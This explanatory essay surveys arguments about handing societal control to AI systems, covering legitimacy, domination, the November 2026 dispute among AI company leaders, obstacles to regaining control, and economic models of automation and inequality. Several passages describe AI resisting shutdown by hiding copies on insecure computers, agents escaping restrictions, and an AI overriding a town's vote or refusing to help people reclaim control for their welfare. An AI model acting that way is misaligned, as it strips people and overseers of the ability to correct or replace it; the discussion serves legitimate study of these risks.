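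Whether people are worse off also depends on the comparison. The country's people may be better off than they were under their own politicians, but worse off than they would be with the same medicine and money and an effective vote. Two people who disagree about a peaceful handover may simply be making different comparisons.

### Why want control at all

Much of the value of control is that it protects people from mistreatment, as a good lease protects a tenant from an unkind landlord. If the machines reliably treat people well, people no longer need that protection. But control may also be part of a good life in itself, in which case good treatment can't replace it. Of the theorists discussed above, hedonists would deny that control is good in itself, desire theorists would accept it for people who want control, and list theorists would accept it if self-direction is on their list.

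Rulers also need a right to rule, however well people's lives go under them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews what political philosophers have said about this right and applies it to a superintelligent authority with limited powers. The philosopher David Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the idea that whoever knows best may therefore give the orders. A doctor who knows exactly what her patient should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. By the same reasoning, the systems' correct prediction about the beach gave them no right to overrule the town.

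Rost describes several tests of legitimacy that the country would fail. John Rawls required that governments justify their power with reasons all citizens can follow. Jürgen Habermas required that laws come from discussion among free and equal citizens. The machines' decisions would not, however clearly they explained them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) likewise holds that a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy if an AI system bypassed due process to reach it.

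Rule by machines is easier to justify on Joseph Raz's account. He holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves. The townspeople can judge whether they like the beach, but they would find it much harder to judge twenty years of economic policy if the systems also compiled the statistics.

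Democracies hand some power to unelected experts, such as central bankers. Rost argues that this works because legislatures can follow what a central bank does and take its powers back. Rost sets out six conditions for giving an AI system a role in government and finds that a superintelligent authority fails four of them. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the authority to problems that lower levels of government can't handle and by making the arrangement more resilient. The other two conditions are that the authority give reasons people can follow and that it not dominate them. Rost thinks meeting these would require new political theory.

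This may be too pessimistic about whether a very capable system could justify its decisions to ordinary citizens, since people can often check an argument they could never have thought of. It is harder to know whether the justification it gives is why it acted. Rost also holds that failing any one condition is enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly.

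If the country had chosen the whole arrangement in a fair referendum two generations ago, that would answer many of these complaints for the people who voted. It would do little for their grandchildren, who never agreed to the arrangement and can't vote to end it.

### Kind masters

The word "disempowerment" covers several losses, and the country has suffered only some of them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates them as follows:

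- Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good daily lives, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales, a philosopher, writes about AI systems that seize power and don't care about human flourishing, and he mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad. But the terms are just as useful for a peaceful handover to systems that do care. The country's people are disenfranchised, because no human decision affects its future, but they are hardly incapacitated.

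It is harder to say whether the machines dominate people. Bales borrows an example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and he uses it for their good, so nobody would call them disempowered. The machines have the coach's good intentions, but people cannot leave their control the way a player can leave the team.

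The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without the other having any control over the interference, even if it means well and never interferes. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In 2023 Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI and concluded that even a friendly superintelligence would be people's master and they would be its pets. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doesn't mind the idea and has said that we want to be "the family pet".

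Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. An all-powerful God could interfere with people at will, and they could not control or overthrow him. If domination is reason enough to wish that a friendly superintelligence didn't exist, it is also reason enough to wish that God didn't, which many people who value freedom would find hard to accept. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop them for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children. Luck also imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In that case, a superintelligence that could step in would be better than one that couldn't.

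The alien example works, but it justifies stopping people from doing something monstrous to others, and the townspeople only wanted to keep their boats. Luck also accepts that people would lose some freedom, argues only that the loss may be worth it under the right kind of agent, and isn't confident that a superintelligence would qualify. In Luck's comparison, God is perfectly good by definition, whereas an AI system's goodness would depend on how some company had trained it.

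Control over machines might also be a kind of domination. As Chin and colleagues recount, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that writers on AI too readily assume that more control is better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people usually isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. If some AI systems were persons, or enough like persons, complete control over them could be wrong. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues from virtue ethics that training a highly capable agent to be subordinate would seriously damage its chances of flourishing. It adds that dismissing the welfare of AI systems doesn't remove the problem, because a system built to obey is also easier to push into unsafe behaviour.

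Bales also argues that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the say. That wouldn't be a reason to create such a society, since people can object to creating it even if they would owe its AI members a fair share once it existed.

None of this requires people to let the machines rule them. Norway and Sweden don't control each other, and people could in principle live beside AI systems on similar terms. The townspeople complain that they couldn't keep their own harbour, and they could have kept it without owning or commanding anybody. Nyholm's argument counts against some ways of keeping control, such as building servants that can't refuse, but not against people's claim to run their own affairs.

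### The case for a deliberate handover

People have governed badly for most of history, and others have suffered wars, famines and preventable disease as a result. This is a reason to question the argument's assumption so far that human control is worth keeping. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and writes that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". He compares human decision-makers in a world with aligned AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and a child's dignity does not depend on making such decisions.

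Handing power to AI could even give people more control over what they care about. Voters in many countries have wanted affordable housing for decades without getting it. If an AI government found out what they wanted and delivered it, they would achieve one of their goals, although control also requires being able to set different goals later. Davidson suggests that each citizen could have an AI system to represent their political interests, which would make politicians and officials easier to monitor.

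The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by a wise elite partly on the ground that no group had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost notes that a superintelligence might seem to have at least the knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting their political power, and rule by a superintelligence would be the extreme case of that argument.

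Some people worry that the beneficiaries would have nothing left to live for. Bostrom addresses this problem in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He suggests that even after machines had taken over all the necessary work, people could fill their lives with pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and goals they set for themselves or one another.

A parent whose child is dying of a disease that an AI-run health system would have prevented may see an effective vote as a luxury. Any objection to a handover has to take seriously that keeping worse decision-makers in charge also kills people.

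Davidson's argument is about systems that really are aligned, but people would have to decide whether to hand over control before they could be sure of that. If they were wrong, or if the systems later changed, they would have no way to enforce the good treatment they had been promised. If the systems had a 1% chance each year of drifting into policies that are bad for people, and nobody could correct them, the chance that they would still treat people well after a century would be about 37% (0.99^100). If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the answer would be about 99%. Both yearly rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one. Elected governments go wrong far more often, but voters can often remove them after a few years. Justifying a permanent handover therefore requires much greater confidence in the machines than justifying a reversible one, even if the machines treat people equally well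 at the start.

Self-interest could partly replace enforcement as a restraint on machines. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence as a "rational autocrat" that gains from what people produce and so has reason not to ruin them. It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share so that people would produce more. People still do worse in the model than they would if they could punish the superintelligence. The restraint also lasts only while machines gain something from people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that gain to end.

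Where possible, it is better for people to delegate a great deal to machines but keep the power to take it back. Davidson's argument mostly supports this too, since nearly all of the benefit comes from the machines doing the work well. The drawback is that people would sometimes overrule the machines and be wrong, as the town might have been if it had kept a harbour that it enjoyed less.

### The dispute of November 2026

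In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued about this in public. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported on opinion inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agree that people are going to pass authority to superintelligent systems, and that doing so is often right if it is done safely. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the machine is safer.

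Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives depend on a decision. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

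Rival executives had spoken against a handover before the article appeared, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency, control and voice "a terrible sales pitch".

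Amodei replied on X the day the article came out. He denied believing that people should surrender their free will to AI and wrote that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency ...". This argument from legitimacy would hold even if the machines governed better. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which speed doesn't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

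Amodei's main complaint was that the article had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thinks more autonomy for AI in such work is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI systems from developing more powerful successors on their own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026) that he also said people may want to keep doing some things themselves even where AI does them better.

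Amodei, Altman and Wang take fairly similar public positions, since all three reject handing society over to machines. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any differently. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks Amodei has a legitimacy problem of his own. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted to build machines meant to replace human labour, and that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build them. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta.

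Amodei's distinction is sensible and removes much of the apparent conflict with his earlier remarks, because a person can want AI to drive ambulances and still want parliaments to make the law. The distinction is less clear in cases between these two. An AI system that decides which patients a hospital treats first is doing a task, as one that reads scans is, but it is also settling a question of fairness.

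Tasks given to machines can also add up to governing. In the harbour town, the systems surveyed the residents, forecast what they would enjoy, drew up the plans and built the beach. A town council could reasonably give any of those jobs to a machine. The systems governed only when they set the vote aside, and in a real town that might never happen so openly. If the councillors relied on the same systems for the survey, the forecast and the plans, they might approve the beach themselves.

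## Why people might be unable to take control back

A council that approves whatever its AI systems draw up could still vote to stop using them. The fear that such a vote might come too late rests largely on a comparison with other animals. People dominate other species largely because they are more intelligent, so a species that gives up its dominant position may never regain it.

### The gorilla problem

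Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he notes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what people allow them. Toby Ord similarly writes in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) that humanity can choose its future while chimpanzees and blackbirds can't. Ord doesn't think that no longer being the most intelligent beings on Earth would be so worrying by itself, since people might find ways to stay in control. He is concerned because the researchers looking for those ways have found the work much harder than they expected.

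In a statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell said the problem is how to keep power "forever" over entities that will become more powerful than people. Control has to last forever if people can't recover from losing it, so a method that works for fifty years and then fails once is not good enough.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that he knew of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He added that the difference in intelligence between them is small and that the baby's control took a lot of evolution to produce (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). By August 2025, he was proposing that developers build AI systems that care for people as a mother does,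 and stop trying to dominate the systems (Fortune, 2025).

A baby is an odd model for human control. It can get fed by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives, so by Chin and colleagues' definition it controls very little. If Hinton's proposal worked, people might be very well looked after without being any closer to running their own affairs. They would also stay dependent, because they would not outgrow a superintelligence as children outgrow their parents' care.

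The gorilla comparison leaves out some large advantages that people have over AI systems. People design and own these systems and write the laws that govern them, while gorillas never did any of this with humans. Hinton thinks designing them is less of an advantage than it looks, because developers only write the program that tells a neural network how to learn. The network then extracts its structure from data, and nobody fully knows how the result will work. He compares developers to parents, who can reward, punish and set a good example. But even if he is right about design, people still own the systems and write the laws.

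AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* also finds the reasoning incomplete. Among animals, intelligence doesn't generally go with dominance, and people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. A chess program beats its owner every time, and the owner can still close the laptop. (A chess program can't do anything else, of course, so this is only mild reassurance about systems that can.)

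The comparison with gorillas has another weakness when applied to a peaceful handover, because gorillas never handed control to humans. Their history therefore can't show whether a handover is reversible. The comparison is a reason to expect people to lose a contest with something much more intelligent, but people might fail to regain control without any contest.

### Seven obstacles

Seven things could prevent people from taking control back. Only one, resistance by the AI systems, requires an AI that works against people. The other six could arise even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

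Switching a system off may be too disruptive. Suppose an AI system assigns a hospital's beds, staff and operating theatres, and the health minister objects that it favours younger patients. Stopping it would mean weeks of cancelled operations, so the minister tolerates the favouritism. The more the hospital depends on the system, the worse the system's faults have to be before anyone would stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, cites the scholar Noam Kolt on this problem. Kolt adds that stopping an AI agent may mean stopping every other agent it has passed work to.

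The minister's decision is harder if the only choices are on and off. A minister who could change the age rule without shutting down everything else would probably do it the same day. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which examines incidents where AI agents failed their users, found that controls tended to be all or nothing. For example, the design company Figma responded to a misbehaving AI feature by disabling it altogether. Users who regained control usually did so from outside the product, such as through an administrator or a second device.

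People may also have lost the skills to do the work themselves. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes the option to take over again from the capacity to do so. A tax authority may be entitled to assess company accounts by hand but unable to, because the last inspector who knew how retired ten years ago. Controlled experiments have measured some loss of skill among people who use AI, but they don't show whether the skill would return. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume that people need some existing ability to learn more. In their mathematical model, people who have lost nearly all of a skill recover it extremely slowly, even after the AI is gone. This seems too pessimistic for any one person, since complete beginners learn to fly aeroplanes every year, but those beginners depend on teachers who can already fly.

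Rebuilding lost expertise also takes money. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that this spending must compete with the latest crisis and with AI systems that already work. Much of the paper is speculative, but this claim is plausible. Few finance ministers would fund ten years of training for tax inspectors when software already collects the tax well.

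Decisions can also become too fast or too complex for people to review. An official who has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without checking them properly. These overseers still have formal authority, but may be there mainly to take the blame. They can't easily tell which decisions they should take back, or whether the system is getting worse. A law could slow down some decisions, such as those on pension policy, where a month's delay matters little, but decisions in missile defence can't wait.

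People who want to regain control may have no way to force the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose leverage when institutions no longer depend on their work, taxes or military service, and the same loss would make it harder to take control back. Once a port's cranes run themselves, for example, dockers can't make it drop its AI scheduler by going on strike. This can happen without a hostile AI, as long as someone, such as the port's owner, prefers to keep things as they are.

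Even an owner who wanted to take back control from AI might be unable to do it alone. A bank that returned to human loan officers would lose customers to its rivals, and an army that put officers back in charge of every shot might lose to one that hadn't. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for workplaces that use AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more to the agents.

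People may stop wanting control, or give up after one failed attempt to regain it. In the scenario Davidson built to make the best case for total disempowerment, people come to care very little about what happens twenty years ahead, and they choose AI systems that play down the risks. A minority still uses truthful systems, but everyone else treats its warnings as an attack on their own status and ignores rigorous studies showing that their own systems are less truthful. A milder version seems more likely. People whose grandparents handed economic policy to AI may find the idea of voting on it as strange as passengers voting on how to land a plane. They might be right to leave it alone. But unless someone keeps checking whether the decision can still be reversed, people won't notice when it no longer can, and their own grandchildren may want to reverse it.

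The last obstacle is that the AI systems might resist. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell rejects the standard reply that people can always "just switch it off". He argues that a superintelligent system would have thought of this and taken precautions. It would do so even without any wish to live, because it could not achieve the objective people gave it if it were off. Russell compares the advice to telling someone to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares. Ord describes one possible precaution: hiding thousands of copies on badly protected computers around the world. Hinton expects control to get harder as AI gets smarter, and Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that even he was alarmed by agents that had recently escaped their restrictions and caused real damage.

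A system that resisted would have much less to do if the other obstacles were already in place. For example, it wouldn't have to hide copies of itself if people depended on the original too much to switch it off.

### A power grid after twenty years

Suppose a country puts an AI system in charge of its electricity grid. The system decides which power stations run and where the power goes, and the 200 operators who used to make these decisions now watch it. It works very well and never resists anybody.

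In the first few years, people could take the grid back fairly easily, because the operators would still know the job and the equipment wouldn't have changed. Bills would rise a little because people run the grid less efficiently than AI does.

The grid company sees no reason to hire new operators, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After seven years, about 96 remain. If each can train one newcomer in two years, the control room could be almost fully staffed again in that time. After twenty years, only about 24 remain, and the same method takes six years, as 24 operators become 48, then 96, then 192. This assumes that the 24 still remember how to do a job they last did two decades ago.

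Meanwhile, from about the tenth year, engineers connect millions of solar panels, car chargers and home batteries to the grid, because the AI system can adjust them all every second. No team of people could do that, however well trained. To run the grid by hand, the country would first have to rebuild it, and homes, hospitals and water pumps would go short of power in the meantime. The government still has the legal right to switch the system off, but it seems very unlikely to use it.

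Taking back control of a power grid becomes difficult as experienced operators leave, and unrealistic once engineers have built a grid that only a machine can run. Neither change would look like a loss of control at the time, because employing fewer operators saves on wages and the new grid makes better use of solar power.

But under Chin and colleagues' definition, the government could stay in control without being able to run the grid by hand, as long as it could switch to a different AI system. If a rival company's system could take over within a month, and public engineers could tell which of the two was doing better, the government would still be in control in the twentieth year, even with no operators. Sienicki and Sienicki also count the ability to replace a system among the things that stop delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment. The most important skills to keep may therefore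 be judging and replacing AI systems, which far fewer people have to learn.

### Dealing with problems as they appear

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why people couldn't respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. He accepts that preparing for a sudden takeover is urgent, because it might be too late to resist by the time one became apparent. But he argues that people would understand a gradual process much better once it had started, and could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone really were losing everything, everyone would have an enormous incentive to stop it. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

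This reply works well when the early signs are easy to see, since a government can count its grid operators and start training more when the number falls. But it is a poor reply when people lose the ability to respond before anything goes wrong, and in the grid example nothing goes wrong for twenty years. Russell gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes. If retraining the operators takes six years, the warning has to come at least six years before anyone needs them.

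A strong incentive is also little help to people who have lost their leverage, like the dockers outside the gate who have every reason to want their port back. Unrest of the kind Jedlička expects might force an earlier response, but in Davidson's own scenario of ignored warnings, the response never comes.

Davidson is more convincing about how hard it is for one side to step back alone. He thinks the leaders of the main states and AI companies are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by cheating if there were only one round, but over many rounds each can punish the other's cheating, so both may do better by keeping to an agreement. This could work for a limit on automated weapons, as long as each side can see the other cheating and neither can win outright by cheating once. In a race to build superintelligence, though, cheating once might well be enough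 to win outright.

### Agents who know more than their employers

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's essay on slow failure, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the fear of people totally losing control doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents, the people one pays for help. A car owner usually knows much less about engines than the mechanic, and the two have different interests. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal. They measure the harm by "agency rents", roughly what the agent can extract because the principal can't see everything. Mechanics sometimes extract such rents by overcharging, but they don't normally end up owning the cars.

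*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI, including systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. The theory is a fair answer to Hinton, at least if knowledge is what counts, because people control better-informed agents all the time. Babies are not the only example of the less informed being in control. The theory also helps with decisions too complex to review. A car owner doesn't have to understand the gearbox, because she can see whether the car runs and ask another mechanic if it doesn't.

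But she is relying on rival mechanics, and ultimately on the courts. Agents do cheat when they can get away with it. If the rival mechanics and the judges were also AI systems, she would be relying on more agents of the same kind. Economists' models also rarely include an agent much more intelligent than the principal, so it is unclear how far their results apply to AI.

The principal must also be able to dismiss the agent. In the twentieth year, the government can't dismiss the grid's AI system unless another one is ready. Hanson's reply is therefore persuasive for a company that hires one AI system out of many, but much less persuasive for a society that has handed over most of its institutions to AI.

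### Help from the AI systems themselves

If AI systems are on people's side, they could help people regain control. They could train new grid operators on simulators, explain their own decisions in terms people can follow, and plan a return to human control in stages so that the power stays on. This would ease the problems of lost skills, complexity and disruption.

Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Systems aligned enough to make real progress on alignment would make their successors better aligned, and those would make further progress. If AI systems instead sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. He accepts that the systems might do neither, in which case the slight misalignment would persist.

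Some obstacles would remain even if AI systems were fully aligned. A system that faithfully serves a government won't help citizens take power back from that government. An aligned system also can't do much for people who never ask for control back. If some systems resist giving up control, people who use one AI to judge another still need to know which one to trust.

If "aligned" means caring only about welfare, an aligned system might refuse to help people take back the grid, because it could correctly predict that they would end up colder and poorer. Asimov's Machines reason in much this way. People could rely on such help only if the systems were willing to assist in their own replacement even when they expected people to regret it.

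### What people could arrange in advance

Most of this would be easier to prepare for before a handover than to repair afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* explains that people can undo an operation only if its designers made it preserve whatever is needed to reverse it, and that nobody can add this later through the interface. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that contracts include a legal "kill switch". Cancelling one agent's authority would also cancel the digital credentials of every agent it had passed work to, so nobody would have to find each one separately.

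People also need to keep the power to stop a system after it changes. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of a group of AI agents that dispatches goods. After every update, somebody with authority should still be able to stop deliveries into a closed region, and the agents should need fresh permission before they start again. For ordinary workplaces, *HAIF* recommends that teams keep a register of what they have delegated, why, and how well it has gone. It also recommends making it routine to take work back, so that doing so doesn't look like an admission of failure.

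People need practice to keep the necessary skills. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more of their ability than people in the baseline case. The figure depends on the model, but the idea is sensible. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that do long-term work, so governments can't take money from them in a crisis, and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation. In Sahoo's simulation, weaker measures such as a right to contest AI decisions only delayed the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35. Those dates depend on the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts.

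The government could require the grid to use two AI systems from different companies, each running part of the network and able to take over the rest. A small team could run one region by hand for a few weeks a year. Engineers could let hospitals and water pumps switch to a simpler network that people can manage, which would be far cheaper than keeping the whole grid simple. Parliament could make the systems' authority expire every five years unless members voted to renew it. They might renew it every time without much thought, but someone would at least have to ask whether the country could still manage without the systems.

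These measures would be less effective against a system that resisted, since it could behave perfectly during every drill. They also cost money every year and may never prove useful. A grid company that pays for operators it hardly needs will have higher costs than one that doesn't, so the law would have to impose the same duty on both. For armies and AI developers, imposing the same duty would require an agreement between countries. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI.

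## What economic and mathematical models show

People lose leverage when nobody needs their work, and wages are a rough measure of that need. Economic models of full automation are therefore relevant to control as well as income. The models disagree mostly because economists make different assumptions about what machines can do, how fast machines multiply and who owns them.

### Why wages could collapse before machines can do everything

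Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Walking over rough ground takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet, although people find it effortless. People can do every task in the ranking, but machines can do only those below a frontier, which moves up as technology improves.

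The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with a hundred robot cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry, and it would pay well for a second waiter. This is why automation raises wages at first. But each time machines take over a task, the people who did it move into the tasks that remain, and eventually human labour stops being scarce.

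Korinek and Suh work out when workers start to earn no more than machines. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a machine does a task as fast as a worker does. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task has ten times as many machines as each human task has workers. At 80%, it has two and a half times as many. At ten-elevenths, or about 91%, the numbers are equal. From then on, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine and so earns no more, even though machines still can't do the other 9% of tasks.

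Wages can fall steeply after they peak. If the tasks are strong complements, wages in this example peak at almost seven times what people would earn without machines, when machines can do about 82% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91% of tasks, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak and are back where they started. Output grows throughout, reaching eleven times its original level at that point.

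Saving works in the other direction because it lets the economy build more machines, which makes the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
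| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Even an endless supply of tasks that only people can do doesn't guarantee good wages. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, long-run wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, saving can't keep up with automation and wages collapse. Wages can also collapse if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When such a resource has a 10% share of output in the model, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

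In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse from about 1.40 units to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, and stay there, while output settles into growth of 18% a year. The model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so it becomes very rich despite losing most of its pay. The model is good evidence that people could lose their value as workers quite suddenly, but it can't show how many of them would be poor.

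Korinek and Suh also consider societies that choose to keep some jobs human, such as judge and priest. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep rising after machines can do everything. Slowing automation can also help workers, but the economy then loses a growing share of its potential output.

### Well paid, but no longer needed

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo is more optimistic about pay but more pessimistic about people's leverage. Restrepo separates two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Once AGI exists and computing power keeps expanding, machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary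 work.

If computers can do all human work, workers' wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing that could replace them. For example, an accountant would earn no more than $40,000 a year if a computer could do the job for that amount. The same limit applies to actors, because theatres would switch to machines if human actors cost more. Total output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If the world had 999 times as much computing power as it would take to reproduce all human work, wages would make up at most 0.1% of income.

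Restrepo also proves that total wages in this economy never fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so moving them can't increase the total. They must already be producing, and earning, at least as much where they are.

This result is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy has no computing power before AGI. In Korinek and Suh's, machines already do 61% of tasks at the start and push wages far above what people could earn unaided. When automation is complete, wages in their basic model fall back to the unaided level. Wages don't fall below that level in either model, but workers could still lose most of what they earn today.

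The guarantee covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose badly. It also depends on human skill and computing power being the only scarce resources. If farmland is scarce too, people in the zone without AGI would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own the land, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. Renters who own no land would receive none of the land income and could still end up worse off.

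How much warning people get depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in a profession, and its members' pay drops immediately.

Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working. "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," Restrepo writes. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this, and it happens in Restrepo's model even though workers as a group are paid at least as well as before. People could learn little from their good pay about whether a general strike could still change anything.

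### From one household to many owners

Neither of these models shows who gets the income from the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, applies the French economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality to an automated economy. Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich families bought more hammers, the return on hammers fell and the wages of people who could swing them rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

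Robots that can work without people would remove this check. Capital's share would then rise towards 100%, and the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of wealth, which is far more unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

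Trammell and Patel also claim that inequality would keep growing without a global and highly progressive tax on capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, rightly separates this claim from the one about labour's share, because if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but would stop growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case in such a world, a much richer and "unprecedentedly static" Norway. Everybody there lives well, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting anything beyond their own social circle.

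For inequality to grow further, some owners must keep saving more or earning higher returns than others. Trammell and Patel expect both. Their best evidence on returns is that young, fast-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors can't buy in. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might make it easier for small savers to pool their money and get the same returns as the rich, so this part of their forecast is less secure than the part about wages.

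### An illustration of a shrinking share

People can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks if businesses run by AI earn higher returns than businesses run by people. This would be relative disempowerment. The following example uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. People run businesses worth 95 units, which grow by 4% a year, and AI systems run businesses worth 5 units, which grow by 25% a year.

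| Year | Human-run wealth | AI-run wealth | Total | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 141 | 47 | 187 | 75% |
| 20 | 208 | 434 | 642 | 32% |
| 30 | 308 | 4,039 | 4,347 | 7% |

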